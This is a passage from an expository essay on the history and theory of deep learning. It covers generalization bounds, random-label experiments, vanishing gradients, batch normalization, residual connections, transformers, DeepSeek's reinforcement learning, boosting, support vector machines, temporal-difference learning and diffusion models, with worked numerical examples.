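With 1,000 rules and 5,000 examples, the last term is about 0.03, so the learner will do at most three percentage points worse on new cases than on the examples. A small image-recognition network might have 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each and be trained on 50,000 pictures. Its weights have 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings, so ln N is about 37 million and the last term is about 19. The formula then limits the error rate only to about 1,900%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

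#### Random labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed that the problem with such guarantees goes beyond looseness, which alone would not make them misleading. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. A standard network of about the size just described learned all 50,000 random labels. On new pictures it was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

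When trained on the true labels, the same network also got all the training pictures right, and about 86% of new ones, even without the usual measures against overfitting. The number of weights, the number of examples and the training error were the same in both cases. A theory that uses only these three quantities must therefore predict the same error on new pictures for both networks, although one is wrong on about 14% of them and the other on 90%.

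Classical statistics also predicts that mixing data from different sources can make learning harder, but language models usually benefit from variety. Windows on Theory suggests that training a large network is more like teaching a student than fitting a curve, since a student gets better at calculus by also doing some algebra.

#### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert published a theorem showing that all learners do equally well on cases they have not seen, averaged over every possible way the world could be. In the earlier example of the switches and the lamp, if every pattern is equally likely, the lamp is as likely to be on as off in any untried setting, so no method of guessing can do better than chance. The theorem can seem to make the search for a better learner hopeless.

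This is the "no free lunch" theorem, and it applies to children as much as to computers. Children learn anyway, so their world can't be a random draw from all possible worlds. The theorem proves that a learner needs an inductive bias, but it doesn't settle which bias, how general it can be or whether anyone needs a theory to find it. A single bias may work in many fields. Micah Goldblum, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper on the theorem that data from very different fields tend to have simple underlying patterns and that neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model, which compressed music, DNA and computer code after training on none of them, also suggests that one bias can be this general.

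#### Is there a theory now?

Wilson later argued in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that an older kind of theory can account for the random-label experiment. It measures how briefly the rule a network learned can be described, in a code chosen before seeing the data, instead of counting all the rules the network could have learned. In the formula, 0.69 times the length of the description in bits replaces ln N.

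The theory can now distinguish a network trained on random labels from one trained on the true labels. A network that fits the random labels needs a long description, because anyone who has the pictures and the network can recover all 50,000 labels. Each label takes about 3.3 bits, so the description takes at least 166,000 bits. The last term of the formula is then about 1.07, and the theory rightly gives no guarantee. If a network trained on the true labels could be compressed to 13,000 bits (an invented figure), the same term would be 0.30, and the network would be wrong on at most 30% of new pictures.

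Researchers have calculated real guarantees in this way, even for language models, but usually for heavily compressed versions that perform worse than the originals. The theory also does not fully explain why gradient descent finds a rule with a short description when so many other rules fit the data. Simon and colleagues think a scientific theory of deep learning is still on its way. A writer on the blog Windows on Theory strongly suspects that no complete theory exists and expects different aspects of deep learning to need different explanations.

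The part that does exist has something to say about the learning gap. Rearranging the formula and leaving out the small constant gives the number of examples that is enough to keep the last term below a chosen value, ε:

n = 0.69 × (description length in bits) ÷ 2ε²

If a learner's prior lets it describe the right rule in a hundredth as many bits, it can learn the rule from a hundredth as many examples. People may learn quickly because the rules that matter to them are short in the brain's own code. This is a useful way to think about sample efficiency, but it mostly restates the problem, since someone still has to find a code in which grammar or driving is short. A future theory might derive such a code. Until then, researchers can test candidate codes by experiment, as Yang and colleagues did with grammar.

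## Past breakthroughs found by experiment

Several times, machine learning researchers have changed a few lines of code and overcome an obstacle that looked fundamental. In most cases they measured the improvement first and explained it years later, if at all. If the gap with human learning is the same kind of obstacle, someone may close it the same way.

### Why deep networks would not train

A network with many layers can build complicated features out of simple ones, for example shapes out of edges and faces out of shapes. By the 1980s researchers had a method for training such networks, called backpropagation, which finds the gradient for every weight by working backwards from the error at the output, one layer at a time. But extra layers often made a network worse, and by the 1990s most of the field had given up on deep networks. According to *Understanding the difficulty of training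 deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010), nobody appears to have trained deep networks successfully before 2006, although image networks were a partial exception.

One cause lies in the individual units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, the non-linearity. For decades a common choice was the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

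sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

slope = output × (1 − output)

The slope is greatest when the output is 0.5, and even there it is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at every layer. If the weights neither enlarge nor shrink the signal, then after ten layers at most this much remains:

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

The first layer receives about a millionth of the original signal and hardly learns, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. It gets much worse when units saturate, meaning their outputs are stuck near 0 or 1. At an output of 0.99 the slope is about 0.01, and ten such layers leave 10⁻²⁰ of the signal. Glorot and Bengio observed this saturation in sigmoid networks. The last hidden layer saturated almost at once, and it eventually recovered in a network with four hidden layers but never in one with five.

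The rectified linear unit uses a simpler curve, max(0, x), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is active, so multiplying by the slope at each layer doesn't shrink the signal as it passes back through active units.

The weights also multiply the signal, so their starting values matter. Glorot and Bengio calculated that under the usual rule for choosing random starting weights, the variance of the signal fell to a third at each layer. Over ten layers, that shrinks the signal's typical size by a factor of 243, even if the non-linearity doesn't shrink it further. They worked out a range of starting weights that keeps the variance roughly steady, and networks that started this way learned substantially faster. The calculation wrongly treats the network as linear, but the approximation was close enough to be useful.

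### Layer-by-layer pretraining and its replacement

The first widely used remedy was more elaborate. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh introduced a method that trains one layer at a time. The first layer learns to model the inputs without any labels. The researchers then freeze it and train a second layer on its outputs, and so on up the network. Backpropagation comes last and only has to adjust weights that are already sensible. (Developers of today's language models use the word "pretraining" for something different, since they train all the layers together.)

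Five years later, *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) compared networks with and without this preparation. The table gives their error rates on new images. Tanh is a function similar to the sigmoid, with outputs between −1 and 1.

| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Distorted characters | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, no pretraining | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
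| Rectified, no pretraining | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| Rectified, with pretraining | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |

Rectified units did better than tanh on all four tasks. On the two larger datasets, images of characters and toys, they did as well without pretraining as with it. Glorot and colleagues had worried that a unit with a slope of zero would block learning, so they also tried a smooth version of the unit. Without pretraining, it did worse than the rectified units on every task.

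Researchers had described vanishing gradients by 1994, but they took more than 15 years to adopt the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a simple activation function that reduces the problem.

### Hinton's four reasons

In *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, a set of lecture slides from 2015, Hinton said that "we all drew the wrong conclusions" about why backpropagation had failed in 1986. He gave four real reasons:

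- The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers chose the starting weights "in a stupid way".
- They used the wrong non-linearity.

The first two concern scale and the last two concern engineering, so none is a missing theory. Hinton's estimates are loose, however. In an earlier course, the University of Toronto's *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, he said the computers had been thousands of times too slow and the datasets hundreds of times too small, and he did not list the non-linearity. He also recalled in that course that many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a rival method that worked better at the time, needed less expertise and had "much fancier theory".

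If Hinton is right, neither kind of change would have been enough alone. Someone who tried rectified units in 1986 would have had too little data and too slow a computer to show much benefit. It is less obvious that faster computers would have been insufficient without the engineering changes, but a later experiment with sigmoid units, described below, suggests this.

### AlexNet

In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, combined the four remedies in a competition based on the image collection ImageNet. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million photographs, and the programs then had to name the object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. Leading vision groups entered systems with many hand-designed stages, while AlexNet learned its features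 from the pictures. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, according to lecture notes from the University of Waterloo. The result contradicted the 1992 argument that networks could not do difficult tasks unless people built in the important features.

AlexNet had seven hidden layers, all with rectified units. Its early layers were convolutional, meaning that they applied the same small feature detectors at every position in the picture, an idea from the 1980s. A detector for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights. It fits in 28 × 28 = 784 positions in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, so a separate detector for each position would need 19,600 weights in total. AlexNet also used dropout, a newer technique that ignores each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half each time the network processes a training example. This makes the network less likely to memorise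 examples through combinations of units that only work together.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton could describe each part of their network with existing concepts, and the competition measured how well the whole network performed. But nobody could explain why a network with far more weights than training pictures did well on new pictures, and researchers are still working on an explanation.

### Batch normalization

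By 2015 researchers could train networks with 20 or more layers, but slowly and with careful tuning. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed standardizing the values passed between layers. For each unit, their method subtracts the mean of its values across a batch of training examples and divides by the standard deviation. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four pictures, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the values become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then rescales and shifts the results by two amounts that it learns, so it can undo the change if that helps.

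Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on a strong ImageNet network that normally took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding batch normalization alone cut this to 13.3 million. It also allowed the network to train at five times the original learning rate, a rate at which the network broke down without it. With the higher rate and several smaller adjustments, the network reached the same accuracy in 2.1 million steps, and a version with a still higher learning rate reached 74.8%.

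They also replaced the rectified units with sigmoids. The network with batch normalization reached 69.8% accuracy, while the one without it never exceeded 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. They trained both networks on modern computers with more than a million labelled pictures, so scale alone was not enough to make a deep sigmoid network learn.

#### The wrong explanation

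When one layer's weights change, the next layer receives different inputs and has to adapt to them. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing it. Many other researchers repeated this explanation. In his 2017 "alchemy" talk, Rahimi asked for evidence to support it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization works by stabilizing each layer's inputs. They added random noise after each normalization and changed the noise at every step, so that the inputs shifted more than in a network without batch normalization. If the explanation were right, the benefit should have disappeared. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with normal batch normalization, and much better than one without it. A network without batch normalization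 did not train at all when given the same amount of noise. They also measured internal covariate shift by how much each layer's gradient changed when earlier layers were updated, and found at least as much of it in networks with batch normalization as in networks without.

Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalization helps by making the loss smoother. Training goes wrong if the gradient has changed by the time a step is complete. When the loss is smoother, the gradient remains a good guide over a longer step, so engineers can use a higher learning rate. The researchers supported this explanation with measurements and with proofs under certain conditions. But other ways of rescaling the values helped about as much, which suggests that the one Ioffe and Szegedy picked isn't special.

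In the same year, *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization (2018)* proposed another explanation, that batch normalization works by letting training adjust the length and direction of a set of weights separately. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning (2021)*, a mathematical survey, included the smoothing explanation as a proposition, but the proposition guarantees a large effect only in certain situations. By 2018, thousands of people had used the method successfully for three years while believing an explanation that the evidence did not support.

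### Residual connections

Once researchers could train deep networks, they kept adding layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20. Overfitting could not explain this, because the deeper network also made more errors on its training images.

The result is strange because the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one by using the same weights in its first 20 layers and passing their output unchanged through the other 36. Gradient descent did not find this solution or anything as good.

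He and colleagues therefore made passing the input along the default. They added a connection that skips over a couple of layers and adds the original input to whatever those layers compute:

output = F(input) + input

If the best output for an input of 10 is 10.1, a plain pair of layers has to learn to produce 10.1, but a residual pair only has to learn the difference, 0.1. If the best output is the input itself, the residual pair's weights can shrink towards zero. Adding the input back needs no extra weights and almost no extra computation, so the ImageNet comparison isolated its effect unusually well. The table gives the error rate for a single guess.

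| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual network | 27.88% | 25.03% |

With the new connections, adding layers reduced errors again. Kaiming He and his colleagues trained networks with up to 152 layers, and a combination of six residual networks won the 2015 competition. Its error rate was 3.57% when allowed five guesses per image, less than a quarter of AlexNet's.

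He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients, the obvious explanation, were unlikely to have caused the original problem, because their plain networks used batch normalization and the gradients they measured were a healthy size. Training three times as long did not help either. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly and left the reason for future work. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability (2019)* later offered one explanation, that residual connections make a network less sensitive to small disturbances. In its simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 without residual connections and by 1.5 with them. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics (2026)* nevertheless attributes the problem to vanishing or exploding gradients, despite the measurements He and colleagues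 reported more than ten years earlier.

### The transformer

Until 2017 the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. Many also used attention, a way of looking back at particular words, but nearly always as an addition to the recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept attention and removed the recurrent part. The transformer became the basis of today's language models.

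#### How attention works

Take the sentence "The cat scratched the door because it was hungry". To interpret "it", the network has to draw on information about the cat. Attention does this in five steps:

1. The network computes three lists of numbers for every word, using weights it has learned. The query represents what information would be useful for that word, the key represents what the word can supply, and the value is the information itself.
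2. It compares the query for "it" with the key of each word, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high total means a good match.
3. It divides each total by the square root of the length of the lists.
4. It turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. To do this, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result and divides by the sum, an operation called softmax.
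5. It multiplies each word's value by that word's weight and adds everything up. The sum becomes the new representation of "it".

Suppose each list has four numbers and the query for "it" is (2, 1, 0, 1). The table includes only three of the words, and all the numbers are invented.

| Word | Key | Total | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 84.4% |
| door | (0, 1, 3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 11.4% |
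| it | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The new representation of "it" therefore consists mostly of information from "cat". The network learns this link through gradient descent, which adjusts the weights that produce the queries, keys and values to improve the network's predictions.

The division in the third step keeps the totals from getting too large. If the numbers in a query and a key are random with a variance of 1, lists of 64 numbers give totals with a standard deviation of 8. With totals that large, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one word. The softmax curve is almost flat at that point, so the gradient is close to zero. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

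The first transformers ran eight of these comparisons side by side in each layer, so that one might follow grammar while another linked pronouns to nouns. Since attention by itself ignores word order, Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position. When the model writes a translation, a mask stops it from using words it has not yet produced. Each layer also depends on earlier discoveries, since it contains a small network of rectified units and has residual connections and a variant of normalization around both the attention and the network.

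#### What it achieved

A recurrent network processes 1,000 words in 1,000 consecutive steps, and information from the first word has to be preserved through all of them to affect how the network processes the last word. Attention connects any two words directly and handles every pair at the same time. This takes a million comparisons for 1,000 words, but graphics cards are good at doing many simple calculations at once.

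On a standard English-to-German translation test, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was about 26.4, from a combination of several models that used more compute.

Vaswani and colleagues could work out in advance that this design would need fewer sequential steps and give information a shorter path, and they expected the shorter path to make distant connections easier to learn. But they used no new theory, and only experiments could show that the translations would be better. Nobody has since derived from theory why the same design also works so well for writing code or recognising images.

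### Reasoning learned from rewards

Before 2024, improving a language model's reasoning usually relied heavily on people to write out solutions or grade the steps. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, showed that a model could learn to reason at length through large-scale reinforcement learning, but OpenAI kept most of the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple version in January 2025.

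DeepSeek made R1-Zero from V3, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, without the usual stage of training on worked examples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the rewards came only from fixed rules that checked whether the answer was correct and whether the response was in the required format.

DeepSeek also used no value function. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the training method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If three of eight attempts at 17 × 24 are right, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. A correct attempt then gets a weight of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.48 ≈ +1.3, and a wrong one about −0.8. The update makes every step of a correct attempt more likely, in proportion to its weight. On an easy question that seven of eight attempts get right,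 each correct answer gets a much smaller weight.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI (2025)* reports. That is about 5 of 30 problems at the start and about 21 at the end. The score reached 86.7% when DeepSeek had the model answer each problem many times and took the most common answer. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek trained the finished version, R1, in additional stages that included worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1 (2025)* reports that R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

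This result passes the tests for an engineering insight because the recipe is short and a program can grade the competition. The explanation is still incomplete. Researchers disagree about how much the training teaches new ways of reasoning and how much it makes the model use abilities from pretraining more reliably.

### How much compute the first demonstrations needed

Sutskever used this history to argue to Patel that a new idea does not need the largest computers. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards. Kaiming He and colleagues also used two for their experiments on small photographs, including the comparison of 20-layer and 56-layer networks. Vaswani and colleagues used eight cards to train their smaller transformer in 12 hours and their larger one in three and a half days. The larger run took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training Grok 4 took roughly 20 million times as many.

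Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer gradually, as it worked well with more and more compute. He said a company with 50 ideas would need a way to tell which one was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but said his company had enough compute to find out.

The follow-up work supports Patel's account. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018) matched the original result on eight cards in under five hours through careful engineering. With 128 cards they raised the score to 29.3 in 85 minutes, and with a much larger dataset to 29.8. A good result on eight cards was enough to make the idea worth trying, but experiments like these showed how much the results could improve.

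Reasoning by reinforcement learning is a weaker example of a discovery that took little compute, since R1-Zero needed a very capable model to start from. DeepSeek found that small models reasoned better if they imitated a large model's solutions than if they were trained with the same reinforcement learning. Someone who had tried the recipe only on a small model might have concluded that it was of little use. Sutskever made a similar point about the 1990s, when people had good ideas but could only give very small demonstrations "that did not convince anyone".

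### Ideas that faded

A list of breakthroughs suffers from survivorship bias because it leaves out the ideas that failed. If researchers try 1,000 promising changes and five transform the field, textbooks will describe five discoveries made by experiment and omit the 995 failures. We therefore cannot use the list to estimate how likely a particular idea is to work, or how long it will take to find the next breakthrough.

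Layer-by-layer pretraining succeeded but later fell out of favour. In 2009 it helped a speech-recognition network lower the best error rate on a standard test from 24.4% to 23.0%. Many researchers thought deep networks needed it. By 2015 Hinton was telling audiences that deep networks could train without it, though it still helped when labels were scarce. Part of the idea survives in language models, which learn from unlabelled data before developers train them for particular tasks.

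Capsule networks were less successful. Hinton had long complained that convolutional networks lose track of how the parts of an object fit together. In a capsule network, small groups of units describe each part's position and angle, and the network combines parts into a whole when their predictions of where the whole should be match. Such a network ought to recognise an object from a new angle without training on thousands of examples. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton reported an error rate of only 0.25% on handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, however, the error rate was 10.6%, while a residual network built by Kaiming He and colleagues had reached 6.43% two years earlier. Capsules were also slow to run, and most researchers moved on.

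That same year, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* traced nearly every AI achievement of the previous decade back to Hinton's work in some way. If even Hinton could not predict that capsules would disappoint, a researcher's confidence in an untested learning principle is not strong evidence that it will work.

Another selection effect matters more for the choice between an insight and a theory. This list includes only solved problems, so it would leave out any that can't be solved without a new theory. Catastrophic forgetting may be one of these. Researchers described it in 1989 and no simple change has removed it, although vanishing gradients also seemed hard to fix for a long time. A few important methods began in theory rather than experiment.

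Bias can also make a good idea look like a failure. Backpropagation looked like one for some 20 years because researchers had too little data and slow computers, and used a poorly chosen activation function. Other dismissed ideas, perhaps including capsule networks, may be in the same position.

### Learning from less data or making use of more

The learning gap is largely that humans need less data than machines, but most of these discoveries made networks easier to train, which let developers use more data and compute.

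Batch normalization saved a great deal of compute, but the ImageNet experiment does not show that it let a network learn from fewer pictures. At 32 pictures a step, the original network went through its 1.28 million training pictures about 775 times to reach 72.2% accuracy, and the version with batch normalization went through them about 50 times. Both networks learned from the same pictures, with more than 1,000 for each category, while a child can learn what a zebra is from fewer labelled pictures than that.

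Residual connections cut the 34-layer network's error rate by 3.5 percentage points with no additional pictures or weights and almost no additional computing. The transformer also beat earlier systems trained on the same set of translated sentences. Both are gains in sample efficiency, but they are far smaller than the factor of 100 or more that separates models from children in learning grammar.

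The transformer can even need more data than the design it replaces. When Google researchers applied it to images in 2020, it did somewhat worse than residual networks of similar size after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better after training on up to 300 million. Residual networks use convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture, while a transformer has to learn this from examples. With enough data, the transformer benefited from being able to learn patterns that don't fit this assumption.

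Reinforcement learning reduced the need for solutions written by people, but models trained with it need a lot of practice. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that long attempts take a lot of compute and that the model learns relatively little from each one.

Convolution is the best precedent for an insight that saves data. A convolutional network applies one detector at all 784 positions in an image, so what it learns from an example in one corner applies everywhere else. Its inventors knew that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image, and they built that fact into the network. No one has found an equally simple fact about language that would let a network learn grammar from less data.

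## Past breakthroughs that began in theory

Some methods that machine learning relies on began with a theorem or an idea from physics, and the experiments came later. Few of these theories both explained the resulting method and guaranteed how it would behave.

### Boosting

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined learning exactly, in a framework known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Under his definition, a learner must have a high probability of finding a rule that is almost always right, whatever mix of examples it is given. Michael Kearns and Valiant then asked whether a much weaker learner, whose rules are only slightly better than guessing, would be enough if someone could combine those rules into one as accurate as they liked.

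Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the answer is yes, and the proof was also a recipe. Train one rule on ordinary examples, a second on a selection of which the first gets exactly half right, and a third on examples where the first two disagree. Then take a majority vote. If each rule is wrong at most 30% of the time on its own examples, the vote is wrong at most this often:

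3 × 0.3² − 2 × 0.3³ = 21.6%

Treating the vote as a single rule and repeating the construction lowers the limit to 12.0%, and then to 4.0%.

The early versions were hard to put into practice, according to the lecture notes *Computational Learning Theory*. Schapire and Yoav Freund spent the next few years on a simpler algorithm, AdaBoost. According to *Weak Learning, Boosting, and the AdaBoost algorithm* (2015), AdaBoost won them the Gödel Prize, an award for theoretical computer science.

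AdaBoost gives every training example a weight and raises the weights of those that the latest rule got wrong. Suppose there are ten examples, each with a weight of 0.1, and the first rule gets three wrong. Its weighted error, ε, is 0.3. The formula in *A Short Introduction to Boosting* sets how much the rule's vote will count in the final decision:

vote = ½ ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε) = ½ ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.42

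AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^0.42, or about 1.53, and the weight of each correctly classified one by e^−0.42, or about 0.65.

| | Each of the 3 wrong | Each of the 7 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 |
| After multiplying | 0.153 | 0.065 | 0.917 |
| After rescaling | 0.167 | 0.071 | 1 |

The three difficult examples now carry half the total weight. With these weights, the first rule would do no better than chance, so the next rule has to capture something the first one missed.

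Freund and Schapire also proved that the share of training examples the final vote gets wrong is at most the product of each round's total weight before rescaling. If that total is 0.917 in every round, the limit after 50 rounds is 0.917⁵⁰, or about 1.3%.

Theory led to boosting and guaranteed part of its behaviour, but it explained the results on new cases less well. Experimenters noticed that boosted rules often kept improving on new cases after they had stopped making mistakes in training, which the first analysis had not predicted. Boosted decision trees are still a standard tool for data in tables.

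### Support vector machines

In the 1960s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began to work out when a rule that fits its training data will also fit new data. Their statistical learning theory eventually led to the support vector machine, which Cortes and Vapnik (1995) described in *Support-Vector Networks*. It places the data in a space with many more dimensions and separates two classes there with a flat boundary.

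For example, let −2 and 2 belong to one class and −1 and 1 to the other. No single cut along the number line separates them. If each number gets its square as a second coordinate, the points become (−2, 4), (2, 4), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and any horizontal line between heights 1 and 4 separates the classes. A support vector machine uses the line at height 2.5 because it leaves the widest gap. This rule comes from the theory, in which a guarantee can depend on the width of the gap rather than the number of dimensions. Engineers could therefore add a huge number of coordinates with less fear of overfitting.

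The theoretical guarantees for support vector machines were loose, and specialists accepted in the late 1990s that no theory yet ensured good results from the machines as people used them. The machines still worked well, and on many tasks they did better than neural networks, especially when data was scarce.

*The ups and downs of back propagation*, a 2012 lecture, ends with two bets from 1995, each lost by the researcher who made it. Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet Vapnik a dinner that by 2000 people would understand why large neural networks do well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use networks like those of 1995.

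Support vector machines became less popular after 2012, probably for two reasons. First, the standard version compares training examples in pairs, and the 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet competition make about 720 billion pairs. The computation a neural network needs for one pass through the data grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Second, someone has to choose the support vector machine's extra coordinates in advance, like the square in the example, whereas a neural network learns its own features. An expert's choice helps a lot with 1,000 examples but can limit the machine's performance with a million.

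Of the theories here, Vapnik's dealt most directly with learning from limited data. But it led to support vector machines, which needed people to supply much of the inductive bias, so they did not explain how a child learns from limited data without that help.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning was used in a program before there was a theory to explain it. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that improved by comparing its evaluations of successive positions. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, noted that such methods had performed well for decades with "no theoretical understanding of how or why they worked".

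Sutton explained the idea with a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecast is 50%, and on Tuesday it is 75%. A conventional learner waits until Saturday to see whether Monday's forecast was too low. A temporal-difference learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it makes Tuesday's forecast.

Temporal-difference learning can also get more out of each example. Suppose a player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to one from which the player has lost 90% of the time, but this time the player wins. A conventional learner associates the unfamiliar position with winning, because it has seen only that one result. A temporal-difference learner also uses the earlier games, and gives the unfamiliar position a value close to 0.1, the known chance of winning from the position that followed.

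Sutton's theory explained an existing method, and he proved that its predictions converge on the right values in certain simple cases. The theory also separated the method from the large programs it had been part of, which made it easier to use elsewhere. Temporal differences became a standard way to learn a value function, the component that Sutskever expects to matter more in language models.

#### The match with dopamine

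Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, found the same calculation in recordings from monkeys. A light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of juice followed. Leaving out a discount for delay, the temporal-difference error at each moment is:

error = reward now + reward expected next − reward expected before

If the juice is worth 1, the errors are:

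| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| After training | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, juice withheld | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Dopamine neurons followed this pattern. Before training, they fired after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired in response to the light instead, and if no juice came, their activity dropped below normal at the moment the juice was due. The match is striking but not pure coincidence, because experiments on animal learning had inspired the algorithm.

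Neuroscientists now dispute how closely temporal-difference models match learning in the brain. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Mice that waited about a minute between rewards needed 94 pairings on average, while those that waited about ten minutes needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time to learn. Standard temporal-difference models don't predict this because they leave the learning rate as a free setting. Burke and colleagues propose that when a reward arrives, the brain instead looks back for what came before it.

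Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) support a broader form of the older view in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*. In their rats, dopamine tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward-looking account against an experiment that seemed to contradict it. If that account is right, the method engineers have been using resembles the brain's but lacks a feature that lets a mouse learn ten times as much from each example when examples are rare.

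### Diffusion models

A drop of ink in water spreads until the colour is even. Physicists can describe each small step mathematically, and if the steps are small enough, the reverse process has the same form. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues applied this to pictures in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They repeatedly added a little noise to each training picture until only noise remained, and trained a network to undo one step at a time. Running the steps backwards from fresh noise then produces a new picture.

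The physics led directly to the method, but the first pictures were poor. Sohl-Dickstein recalled having to squint to see a truck in a coloured blob, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023). Rival image generators made better pictures, and made them much faster. In 2019 Yang Song, a Stanford student who had not heard of the 2015 work, published a closely related method based on different mathematics. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) combined the two methods and made diffusion competitive.

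In their version, each pixel at a given step is a mixture:

noisy pixel = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

Over 1,000 steps, *a* falls from almost 1 to about 0.00004. When *a* is 0.64, the formula becomes 0.8 × original + 0.6 × noise. If the original is 0.5 and the noise is −1, the noisy pixel is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The network receives this value with the rest of the noisy picture and predicts the noise. If it correctly predicts −1, solving for the original gives (−0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction.

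The mathematics also gives a weight for the loss at each step, but Ho and colleagues left the weights out. On small colour photographs, this improved a standard measure of picture quality from 13.51 to 3.17, where lower is better. The best comparable rival had 3.26. The change made the model slightly worse at predicting real pictures, which is the theory's own measure. The original weights had put a lot of emphasis on removing tiny amounts of noise, and without them harder cases counted for more in training.

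Ho and colleagues had found a mathematical link between Sohl-Dickstein's method and Song's that suggested the simpler loss. But only an experiment could show that ignoring part of a correct derivation would make better pictures. The new version also used residual-style networks, normalization and attention, which researchers had developed for other purposes.

A network that reversed the noising process perfectly for its training pictures would only reproduce those pictures, so the original theory does not explain how diffusion models make new ones. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models* that the main variants are the same method with different prediction targets.

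### Maximal update parametrization

Engineers have to choose a network's learning rate, the size of its starting weights and other settings. Trying many combinations on a large model is too expensive, but the best settings for a small model often fail on a large one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues solved much of this problem in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), using a theory of what happens as a network's layers become infinitely wide.

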